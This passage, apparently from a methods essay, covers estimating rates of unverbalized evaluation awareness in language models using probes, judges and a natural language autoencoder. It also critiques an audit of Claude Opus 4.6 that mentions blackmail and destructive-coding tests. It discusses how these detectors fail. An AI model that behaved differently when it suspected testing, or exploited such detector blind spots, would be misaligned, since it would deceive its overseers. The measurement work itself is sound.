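| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.2% | 0.90 points |
| PPI | 3.8% | 1.10 points |
| PPI++ | 4.05% | 0.76 points |
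| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7% | 1.41 points |

They also simulated samples of 2,000 cases, of which 1%, 5% or 10% were labelled. True rates ran from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient-influence-function estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about as often as intended, except that Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it too often when labels were scarce. The simulation did not include rates as low as the auditor's 4%.

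On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, Rogan–Gladen intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide, PPI intervals 0.35 to 0.44, and PPI++ intervals 0.27 to 0.30. The improvement over Rogan–Gladen is probably due mostly to the labels, because by the usual formula the 40 to 50 labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The language-model judges seem to have added little or nothing, as one would expect with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

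Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and gave each model its own labelled answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, while the PPI++ interval ran from +9.0 to +19.5. The PPI++ interval was far narrower but missed the true value, as did three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology. All four compared the same two models and probably shared many labels, so one unrepresentative sample might explain all three misses. J was only 0.09 for this judge on Gemma's biology answers, and Fiedler advises caution with any estimator when it is that low. On mathematics questions, all four PPI++ intervals contained the true difference. (Sharing one calibration sample between models, which Fiedler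 also tested, raises a separate problem.)

These comparisons favour PPI++ partly because every method uses labels from the target population. Rogan–Gladen can also use labels from elsewhere, which may be much more plentiful. If the probe's error rates are the same in both populations, 2,000 negative and 200 positive calibration cases would give Rogan–Gladen a standard error of 0.74 points on the auditor's 9,500 unlabelled transcripts, slightly lower than that of PPI++ with 500 target labels.

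In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) tested how score-based methods perform when the classifier is poorly calibrated. They shifted all of its probabilities towards the positive class by increasing amounts, without changing their order, and estimated rates from 0 to 100% in simulated data with an AUROC of 0.86. Several of the methods sort scores into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin between the labelled and target data. With bins of equal width, errors grew as calibration worsened, and the 90% intervals contained the true rate less often. With bins that each held the same number of labelled cases, performance did not change, because the boundaries moved with the scores. EM was also robust, but the researchers had first recalibrated its probabilities on the labelled data. The distortion affected labelled and target scores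 alike, so the test doesn't show that either method would work if calibration differed between the two.

Precise Quantifier, the method Igiraneza and colleagues propose, jointly estimates the target rate and how positive and negative cases are distributed across the bins, so its intervals include the uncertainty in all of these estimates. In the simulations, its average error was similar to EM's. Its intervals were the narrowest of any method when the AUROC was at least 0.86, or when there were more than half as many labelled cases as target cases. An auditor with 500 labels and 9,500 unlabelled transcripts has far too few labels to meet the second condition. On film and Kindle book reviews, with 250 labelled and 1,000 target cases, EM's intervals were at least as narrow.

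### Choosing a method

Every method in the table needs correct reference labels. Ordinary PPI is missing because PPI++ includes it as the case λ = 1.

| Method | Labels needed | Assumption about the probe | Effect of a change in the true rate | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Random sample of target cases | None | Needs a new sample | The probe is weak or labels are very few |
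| PPI++ or efficient-influence-function estimator | Random sample of target cases | Nobody built it on these labels | Needs a new sample | Target labels are available and the probe is reasonably accurate |
| Rogan–Gladen | Positive and negative cases, which may come from elsewhere | Stable error rates | No bias | Nobody can label target cases, or one large calibration sample serves many tests |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | Enough cases to calibrate the scores | A score implies the same chance of the concept in both populations | Estimate usually moves towards the rate in the labelled data | The mix of inputs changes but the meaning of a score does not |
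| Expectation–maximization | Enough cases to calibrate the scores, with a known share of positives | Calibrated scores, distributed as before among positives and among negatives | No bias | As for Rogan–Gladen, when the scores are well calibrated and say more than a flag |

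## When probe errors depend on features that go with the concept

The Rogan–Gladen estimator works only if the probe's error rates are stable, meaning that they are the same in the calibration sample and the target population. Let T be 1 when the model represents the concept and 0 when it doesn't. Lee and colleagues state the assumption as an equality of conditional probabilities, which for a probe comes to

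P(flag | T = 1) in the target = P(flag | T = 1) in the calibration sample

P(flag | T = 0) in the target = P(flag | T = 0) in the calibration sample

The first equality fixes sensitivity and the second fixes the false positive rate.

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption for language-model judges by noting that people normally use the same judge and instructions on both sets. But using the same probe on both sets is not enough, because a probe's errors can depend on something other than T. The paper lists this among its limitations, with response length, style and prompt type as examples.

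### Error rates are averages

Suppose that N is 1 when a transcript contains a multiple-choice question and 0 when it doesn't. Let f₁ and f₀ be the probe's false positive rates with and without such a question. The overall false positive rate is their average, weighted by how common each kind of transcript is among the negatives:

1 − Sp = P(N = 1 | T = 0)·f₁ + P(N = 0 | T = 0)·f₀

Sensitivity is a similar average over the positives. These averages stay the same if the probe's errors don't depend on N once T is fixed, or if the mix of transcripts stays the same within the positives and within the negatives. If neither condition holds, they generally change.

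The auditor's 5% false positive rate could be an average of 23% on transcripts with multiple-choice questions and 3% on the rest, if one negative transcript in ten contains such a question. If three in ten do in the target population, the false positive rate there is 9%. With a true rate of 4% and unchanged sensitivity, the probe then flags 11.8% of transcripts, and correcting with the old specificity gives 9.1%. With the same probe, threshold and true rate but no multiple-choice questions in the target population, the corrected rate is 1.4%.

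Write ΔSe and ΔSp for the target's sensitivity and specificity minus those of the calibration sample. The error in the corrected rate is then

[π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp] / J

where J comes from the calibration sample. Fiedler derives this formula for judges that grade two different models. With a true rate of 4%, a 4-point change in specificity moves the auditor's estimate by about 5 points. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error, and a small J magnifies it.

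Medical tests have the same problem. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons. Most tests divide a continuous quantity at a threshold, and the disease can be more severe in one population than in another. Both reasons have counterparts in probing, since a probe's score is continuous and some of the tests given to a model are much more obvious than others.

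Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, add that a test developed where a disease is common tends to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. The same could happen here, because the auditor's calibration sample is half positive and the target is only 4% positive. If sensitivity fell to 0.65 and specificity rose to 0.97, the probe would flag 5.5% of transcripts and the corrected rate would be 0.6%. A calibration sample can safely have a larger share of positives than the target only if its positives are of the same kind as the target's.

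### The two-by-two format study

The clearest evidence that this affects evaluation-awareness probes comes from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, published in March 2026. Benchmark questions differ from real users' messages both in context (evaluation or deployment) and in format (rigid templates or free text). The study varied the two separately, with four sets of prompts:

- tests in benchmark format, from the question sets MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
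- free-form tests, for which it used the opening lines of dialogues from the benchmark MuTual
- free-form deployment prompts, from a collection of users' chats called ShareGPT
- deployment prompts in benchmark format, made by having a language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions

It trained a standard probe on only the first and third sets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token. It trained a second probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted context. The table shows the share of each set that each probe flagged as a test.

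| | Test, benchmark format | Test, free-form | Deployment, free-form | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on decorrelated data | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is almost perfect on the two sets it was trained on but misclassifies nearly everything in the other two. These figures are for layer 24, but the standard probe flagged 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten deployment prompts at all five layers in the detailed results.

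Length doesn't explain the failure, because the study matched the lengths of the two training sets. A formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the standard probe flagged almost none of the deployment prompts after they were rewritten in an academic style with no added template. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share flagged from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

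The second probe's success is less certain than the table suggests. The study tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources. MuTual, the study's stated proxy for a free-form test, is also a weak one, because a single line of dialogue hardly looks like a test.

Neither probe flagged as a test any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models. If all of these count as tests, the second probe's sensitivity falls from about 99% to zero on a kind of test it wasn't trained on. Removing the correlation with one nuisance feature did not make its error rates stable in general. The study also covers only one model and only linear probes.

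### Correcting the wrong rate

To see how this affects an estimate, suppose that 10% of cases are tests, half of them free-form, and that 20% of the deployment prompts look like benchmark questions. With the study's figures, 1,000 cases would give the following results.

| | Cases | Standard probe flags | Decorrelated probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 50 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Tests, free-form | 50 | 0 | 50.0 |
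| Deployment, benchmark format | 180 | 170.1 | 13.0 |
| Deployment, free-form | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 219.5 | 112.2 |

The standard probe flags 22.0% of cases. An auditor who calibrated it on benchmark questions and ordinary chats would have measured a sensitivity of 0.988 and a specificity of 1. The corrected rate is then 0.2195 / 0.988 = 22.2%, more than twice the true 10%. The auditor would have seen no sign of this error in the calibration results, because J was nearly 1.

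On the target cases, the probe's sensitivity is 0.494 and its false positive rate is 0.189. Correcting with these values does give 10%, but to calculate them the auditor has to know what share of the tests and what share of the deployment prompts are in benchmark format.

For the standard probe, the auditor can't avoid this by correcting the rate separately within each format. Among prompts in benchmark format, J is 0.988 − 0.945 = 0.043. With 100 labelled cases of each kind in that format, the standard error of the corrected rate would be over 50 percentage points. Among free-form prompts, the probe flags nothing, so J is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Any number of the 770 free-form cases, from none to all, could be tests.

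### When the model makes the same mistake

These calculations treat the 170 flagged deployment prompts as errors. But the auditor wants to count how often the model judges a prompt to be a test, and if the model judges benchmark-like prompts to be tests, most of these flags are correct.

There is some evidence that it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used the same four sets of prompts but asked models whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the format study had probed, had an AUROC of 0.491, which is about chance. The best model in the comparison reached only 0.622. Llama classified prompts by format, so it was usually right about evaluation prompts in benchmark format and almost always wrong about deployment prompts in that format.

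The reasons models give support the same conclusion. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then used another language model to sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and recalling known benchmarks made up about 35%. The trained marker model also reacted far more to benchmark questions than to harmful requests.

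This evidence is indirect, because the question can prompt the judgement, and a model's explanation may not match its computation. A model's answers can also be less accurate than the information in its activations would allow. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reworded one set of questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

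Which probe is better depends on which interpretation is correct. Suppose the model judges every prompt in benchmark format to be a test and every free-form prompt to be ordinary use. The model then judges 23% of prompts to be tests, and the standard probe's estimate of 22.0% is nearly right. The decorrelated probe flags 11.2% of prompts. It finds only 62 of the 230 prompts the model judges to be tests and wrongly flags 50 others, because it has learned to detect the context, which in this case differs from what the model believes.

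An auditor who wants to count judgements should therefore choose prompts whose format is uncorrelated with the model's judgement, rather than with the context. The set needs some benchmark-format prompts that the model judges to be ordinary use and some free-form prompts that it judges to be tests.

### Comparing two rates

People often care less about a rate than about whether it differs between two models, two versions of a model or two kinds of test. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the raw difference is J times the true difference, so it is too small but has the right sign.

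If the error rates differ, the raw rates can differ even when the true rates are identical. Suppose that two models both have a true rate of 5% and that the probe's sensitivity is 0.80 on both. Its specificity is 0.97 on the first model and 0.93 on the second. The detection rates are

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 6.9%

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.95 = 10.7%

With 1,000 transcripts from each model, this difference is about three standard errors, so it would look like solid evidence that the second model suspects tests more often.

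Correcting both rates with a shared specificity of 0.95 makes the comparison worse. The estimates become 2.5% and 7.5%, because dividing by J also enlarges the part of the difference that comes from the probe. The auditor might miss the cause even after checking, because with 200 labelled negatives per model, the 4-point gap in specificity is only about 1.8 standard errors, which auditors would often dismiss as chance.

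In the earlier comparison of two tests of one model, using a single calibration sample reduced the standard error from 3.3 points to 1.8. That gain depends entirely on equal error rates. Across different models, this assumption is harder to defend for probes than for judges that read text. The same judge can grade any model's answers, but a probe usually needs a new direction for each model because the activations differ. Each new probe has its own error rates, even if the training prompts and method are the same. Sharing a calibration sample is more plausible between two fine-tuned versions of one model, though fine-tuning can also change the activations.

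### Evidence on shared calibration

Fiedler tested what happens when a language-model judge's error rates on one model's answers are used to correct its verdicts on another's. The comparison was again between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, but only Qwen's answers had labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

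| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |

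Gemma was more accurate than Qwen in biology, but every interval in the table shows it clearly behind. The correction increased the error in all four rows. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction counted the correct Gemma answers that Mistral Large rejected as wrong, so it estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24.4% instead of 76.6%.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and the difference between the two values before sharing a calibration sample. In biology, this would have prevented the mistake, because Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

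The check would have passed in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, but the corrected comparison still gave the wrong result with high confidence. One reason is that a small difference in J matters a lot when the models are nearly tied. The shared correction underestimated Gemma's accuracy by 7.3 points. By the bias formula, differences in the judge's error rates account for about 5.4 of those points.

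J can also be the same on two models when the probe's sensitivity and specificity differ. For example, specificity may be two points higher on one model and sensitivity two points lower. The corrected rates are then biased by different amounts, so it is better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

These checks need labels for both models, which removes much of the benefit of sharing error rates. Fiedler suggests that later evaluations can share the rates once someone has shown that they are stable for a given judge and set of models. The algebra is the same for probes, but the evidence comes from judges that grade answers, mostly with true accuracies around 70%, so the size of the effect may differ for probes that look for rare judgements.

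### Matching the training and calibration data to the target

The best remedy is to build a probe whose errors don't depend on the nuisance. Besides training on decorrelated data, researchers can use closely matched pairs of prompts. Heidari and colleagues matched their 16 pairs in style, length and topic, so only the wording about evaluation or deployment differed. Matching removes several nuisances at once, but not the wording itself.

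Edits that change only the nuisance can then show how much the probe still depends on it. Even a small dependence can matter. In the format study, the decorrelated probe still had a false positive rate of 7.2% on deployment prompts in benchmark format and 0% on free-form ones. In the example with 1,000 cases, a calibration sample with equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt would give a false positive rate of 3.6%, and the corrected rate would be 8.0% instead of 10%.

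The auditor can reduce this remaining error by matching the calibration sample to the target. The match has to hold separately among positives and among negatives, which is difficult because the auditor can see how common benchmark formatting is overall but not within each group. In the example, benchmark formatting appears in 23% of prompts overall, 50% of tests and 20% of deployment prompts. Using 23% for both groups gives a corrected rate of 9.8% for the decorrelated probe, which is close enough for most purposes, but 21.7% for the standard probe. Approximate matching is good enough only when the probe depends little on the nuisance.

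When a concept is rare, nearly all target cases are negatives, so the overall mix of features is close to the mix among negatives. The mix among positives remains uncertain, but errors in sensitivity matter less. An auditor who can label a random sample of target transcripts for each model being compared can avoid the problem by using PPI++.

### Stratified correction

Stratification avoids having to know the mix within positives and negatives. The auditor divides both the calibration sample and the target cases by the nuisance, corrects the rate within each group, and averages the results:

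π = Σ w_g · (p_g + Sp_g − 1) / (Se_g + Sp_g − 1)

Here w_g is the share of target cases in group g, which the auditor can observe directly, and the other symbols are the detection rate and error rates within that group. The error rates need to be stable only within each group. Lee and colleagues suggest this extension of their method and give the example of using separate error rates for short and long responses.

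For the decorrelated probe, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Among the 230 cases in benchmark format, the probe flags 27.0%. Sensitivity is 0.985 and the false positive rate 0.072, so the corrected rate is 21.7%.
2. Among the 770 free-form cases, the probe flags 6.5%. It makes no errors there, so the corrected rate is also 6.5%.
3. The weighted average is 0.23 × 21.7% + 0.77 × 6.5% = 10%.

With 100 labelled positives and 100 labelled negatives in each format, the standard error is about 1.1 points, which is slightly too small because it treats the probe's perfect results on free-form prompts as exact. The same procedure failed for the standard probe because J was close to zero in one group and exactly zero in the other. Stratification can correct for error rates that vary, but not for a probe that detects only the nuisance.

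Each added feature multiplies the number of groups. Dividing cases by format, language and length, with two values each, gives eight groups. At 100 positives and 100 negatives per group, the auditor would need 1,600 labels. Positives may be very hard to find in some groups, such as free-form prompts that a model represents as tests. Stratifying makes sense only for features that clearly change the error rates and whose frequency differs between the calibration sample and the target. Neither stratification nor matching corrects for a nuisance feature that nobody has thought of.

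### Correcting at several thresholds

Without naming the nuisance, the auditor can check whether the error rates are stable by correcting the rate at several thresholds and comparing the results. If the error rates are stable at every threshold, the corrected rates should agree, apart from sampling error.

Researchers already combine estimates from many thresholds to get a more stable result. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) describes median sweep, which Forman proposed in 2008. This method calculates the corrected rate at every threshold where J exceeds 0.25 and takes the median. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) replaces the median with a mean and uses the range of thresholds that minimizes the variance. Both methods assume stable error rates. Comparing the separate estimates before combining them is a way to test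 that assumption.

This example uses the auditor's probe and the bell curves assumed earlier, with a true rate of 4%. In one version of the target, all negative transcripts score 0.3 standard deviations higher than in the calibration sample. In another, 10% of the negatives score exactly like positives and the rest are unchanged.

| Specificity in calibration | Corrected rate, stable error rates | All negatives score slightly higher | 10% of negatives score like positives |
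|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.0% | 11.7% | 13.6% |
| 0.95 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 13.6% |

When all the negatives shift, the estimates fall from 11.7% to 6.0% as the threshold gets stricter. This trend suggests that the estimates are biased and that the strictest threshold gives the least biased one. But with 1,000 transcripts and 400 labels, the standard error of the difference between the first and last estimates is about 2.8 points, so the 5.7-point drop is only about two standard errors. The auditor has to calculate this standard error directly, for example by resampling transcripts and labels, because all the estimates use the same data.

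In the last column, the estimates agree perfectly and are all more than three times too high. If a share v of the negatives score like the calibration positives, and a share u of the positives score like the calibration negatives, every threshold gives

π(1 − u) + (1 − π)v

The standard probe in the format study comes close to this situation. It scored deployment prompts in benchmark format almost exactly like tests, and free-form tests like ordinary chats. With u = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the formula gives 23%, close to the 22.2% from the original calibration. Correcting at other thresholds would probably have given similar figures. Agreement between thresholds is therefore weak evidence that the error rates haven't changed, especially when a nuisance produces the same scores as the concept, though disagreement is good evidence that they have.

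## Estimating a rate without trusted labels

Even when the auditor can't get reference labels they have reason to trust, for the target transcripts or any others, the detection-rate equation limits what the true rate can be. These limits get tighter as the auditor learns more about the probe.

### Bounds on the true rate

Suppose that the auditor can't measure the probe's error rates but is confident that its specificity is between 0.95 and 1 and its sensitivity between 0.6 and 1. The corrected rate, (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1), rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity. For a detection rate of 8%, its extremes are therefore

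lowest (Sp = 0.95, Se = 1): 0.03 / 0.95 = 3.2%

highest (Sp = 1, Se = 0.6): 0.08 / 0.6 = 13.3%

Every rate from 3.2% to 13.3% fits the data equally well, and more transcripts would not narrow the range. Sampling error in the detection rate widens the range to about 1.4–16.1%.

Learning the specificity would help more than learning the sensitivity. If the auditor knew that specificity was exactly 0.95, the range would shrink to 3.2% to 5.5%, while knowing that sensitivity was exactly 0.80 would leave it at 4% to 10%. The auditor also needs good reasons for the assumed limits. If specificity could be as low as 0.92, false flags alone could account for the whole 8%, and the lower bound would be zero.

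### Cases known to lack the concept

It is often easier to find transcripts in which the model has no reason to suspect a test than ones in which it certainly does suspect one. The auditor can run the probe on these known negatives and use the share it flags, f, as the false positive rate. Since sensitivity can't exceed 1,

p ≤ π + f(1 − π)

and therefore

π ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f)

With f = 5%, this gives the same lower bound of 3.2%, without any positive cases.

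If the model does suspect a test in a few of the controls, f comes out too high, which makes the lower bound lower than necessary but still correct. The bound can be too high if the probe has a lower false positive rate on the controls than on the negatives in the target population. In the earlier example, the probe's false positive rate was 23% on transcripts with multiple-choice questions and 3% on the rest, for an average of 5%. Controls without any such questions would give f = 3% and a lower bound of 5.2%, above the true rate of 4%.

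The controls should therefore resemble the target transcripts in everything except the concept. This is hard for evaluation awareness, because a conversation that closely resembles a test may make the model suspect that it is being tested.

### Latent class models

Known negatives can't give an upper bound on the rate, because that requires some knowledge of sensitivity. Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate sensitivity without a reference test by giving several imperfect tests to the same people. They treat each person's true condition as a hidden category, or latent class, and find the rate of the condition and the test error rates that best fit how often the tests agree. The campylobacter study described earlier used such models.

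Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual doctors err when several of them assess the same patients and nobody has recorded the right answers. Their method starts with a guess about each patient, estimates each doctor's error rates from the guesses, uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests used in two populations where the disease is not equally common.

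Whether such a model can have a unique solution depends partly on having as many numbers from the data as there are unknowns. Two probes sort transcripts into four cells (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags). Because the total is fixed, only three of the counts can vary freely.

| Design | Unknowns | Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes, one population | 5: one true rate, two sensitivities, two specificities | 3 |
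| Two probes, two populations | 6: two true rates, two sensitivities, two specificities | 6 |
| Three probes, one population | 7: one true rate, three sensitivities, three specificities | 7 |
| Four probes, one population | 9: one true rate, four sensitivities, four specificities | 15 |

The first design has too few counts. The second and third have exactly enough, as long as no probe has a J of zero. The second also requires that the two true rates differ and that each probe's error rates are the same in both populations. (Each solution has a mirror image in which "present" and "absent" swap places, so the auditor also has to assume that the probes do better than chance.)

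The information comes from agreement. If two probes' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the covariance of their flags is

π(1 − π) · J₁ · J₂

Suppose the auditor builds a second probe with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. On average, 28 of the 1,000 transcripts will be flagged by both probes. If the two probes' flags were unrelated, that number would be only 6.4. In the statistical model, the whole excess is due to the concept.

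### When probes share their errors

That attribution is wrong if the probes agree for some other reason. Suppose the concept never occurs in the 1,000 transcripts, but 4% of them contain a multiple-choice question. Each of three probes flags 80% of the transcripts with such a question and 5% of the others. The expected count in every cell is the same as for a concept with a true rate of 4%, so the latent class model will estimate a true rate of 4%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. More data will narrow the confidence intervals without correcting these estimates.

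Probes that detect the concept but share some false positives produce a smaller error. In the next table, three probes each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and an overall specificity of 0.95. The true rate is 4%, and one in ten negative transcripts contains a multiple-choice question.

| False positive rate with multiple choice | False positive rate without it | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0% |
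| 23% | 3% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 11.6% |

Each probe flags 8% of transcripts in every row, so in the last row the estimate is further from the truth than the raw detection rate. Shared misses lower the estimate. If one real case in five is so subtle that all three probes are no more likely to flag it than an ordinary transcript, the model's estimate includes only the other four-fifths and is 3.2%.

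Probes that read the same activations are likely to share errors of both kinds. Separately built probes often rely on the same nuisance attributes, and an activation that lies far along one probe's direction also lies far along any similar direction. The designs with exactly enough counts have none left to test whether the probes' errors are independent. Four probes leave six spare counts, which can reveal some violations, but adding more probes would not help if they all responded to multiple-choice questions.

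Known negatives remove half of the problem, because the auditor can see directly how often two probes raise the same false flag. Only the misses then have to be independent. After subtracting the false flags that the controls predict, the auditor has 32 correct flags from each probe, of which the two share 25.6 on average. The first probe catches 25.6/32 = 80% of the cases that the second one found. If it also catches 80% of the rest, the total is 32/0.80 = 40 cases. (The number of false flags depends slightly on the unknown rate, so in practice the auditor solves for both together.)

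Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It would give 4% even in the last row of the table, provided the controls contained the same share of multiple-choice questions as the target's negatives. Subtle cases that both probes miss would still make the estimate too low.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic published rates of unverbalized evaluation awareness for Claude Opus 4.6 that rely on known-negative controls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activation at each token. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any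 description referred to a test.

They found it hard to write instructions for the grader to distinguish descriptions that refer to a benchmark or test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader classifies descriptions as a person would, but not that the descriptions are true of the model. Under the any-token rule, even a small error rate per description can cause many transcripts to be flagged wrongly.

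The distinction isn't always clear in the published examples either. Descriptions counted as aware include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (SWE-bench and GPQA are benchmarks for coding and science). A model could represent that a problem resembles a benchmark item without representing that someone is testing it.

The main controls were 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code. The procedure flagged 2 of them (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested.

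On the blackmail test, the procedure found less awareness than the model expressed in its own writing. This is partly because the procedure sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in a response, and the statement about testing takes up only a short passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test. If the model's statements were sincere, the procedure's sensitivity on this test was well below 1, and sampling more tokens might not have solved the problem.

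### Three manipulations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three changes that should make the model more or less likely to represent being in a test. They then checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction, instead of comparing it with reference labels.

The first was to compare evaluations with deployment. Measured awareness was higher on many of the evaluations than in deployment, where it was low but not zero. The deployment data included the Claude Code transcripts, ordinary user traffic and, as a harder control, traffic with harmful requests or attempts to break the model's safeguards. As in earlier comparisons of this kind, the evaluations and the deployment data also differ in format and subject.

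The second was steering. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that described the model as undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't, and added or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalysed earlier steering runs on nine alignment evaluations. In six, there was almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both measured and stated awareness.

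Steering, like probes, is a partly circular check, since the descriptions might mention tests only because the added direction is associated with testing. The fall in stated awareness is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The direction may also encode more than testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 warns that a similar vector may make a model more conversational and friendly.

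For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just synthesized a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rewriting also removed much of the benchmark formatting, so a readout that responded only to that formatting would have fallen too.

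If the probe were detecting formatting, that could explain the first and third results, but it wouldn't easily explain the second, in which the prompts stayed the same. Together, the three manipulations are reasonable evidence that the measured rate rises when the model is more aware of being tested.

### The published 26%

Anthropic's post announcing the method reports that the autoencoder indicated awareness on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai by people who had opted in to having their data used for training.

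The post gives no sample sizes. If the 26% came from 50 transcripts, as in the Claude Code control, the 95% interval would run from 14.6% to 40.3%. If it came from all 500 problems in the benchmark, the interval would run from about 22% to 30%.

The noise floor is uncertain too. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.5% to 13.7%. For SWE-bench, the lower bound on the true rate is

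(0.26 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 22.9% with a floor of 4%

(0.26 − 0.137) / 0.863 = 14.3% with a floor of 13.7%

The two flagged controls make it harder to choose a lower bound. The autoencoder may simply have described the topic of those conversations, evaluation design, which people rarely discuss when fixing bugs. Excluding them leaves 0 flags in 48 controls, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.4% and gives a lower bound of 20.1%. But transcripts from alignment evaluations may well discuss testing or monitoring, and there the same kind of error could produce false positives.

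All these bounds assume that the controls have at least as high a false positive rate as the benchmark transcripts in which the model doesn't suspect a test. This assumption may not hold, because the part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and may therefore recognize a SWE-bench problem from an activation that encodes only a bug in a familiar software project. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the autoencoder could infer more than the activation contains, although they speculate that this is harder with a single activation than with the whole transcript. The Claude Code controls could reveal such errors only if they included similar problems. Real requests to fix bugs in the same software projects would be a better control.

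No useful upper bound is available. The true rate can't exceed p/Se, but that limit is 100% if the procedure's sensitivity (Se) is 0.26 or less. The blackmail result makes low sensitivity plausible, at least on long transcripts.

The next table applies four combinations of error rates to the two published figures, assuming the error rates are the same on both tests.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | SWE-bench Verified | Destructive coding test |
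|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| 4% | 1 | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| 13.7% | 1 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 4% | 0.30 | 84.6% | 46.2% |

SWE-bench has the higher estimated rate in every row, but that estimate ranges from 14.3% to 84.6%. The manipulations therefore support comparisons but not absolute rates. The detection rate rises with the true rate whenever J is positive, so a rise shows only that J is positive. Given enough transcripts, both a readout with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a perfect one would have passed all three manipulations.

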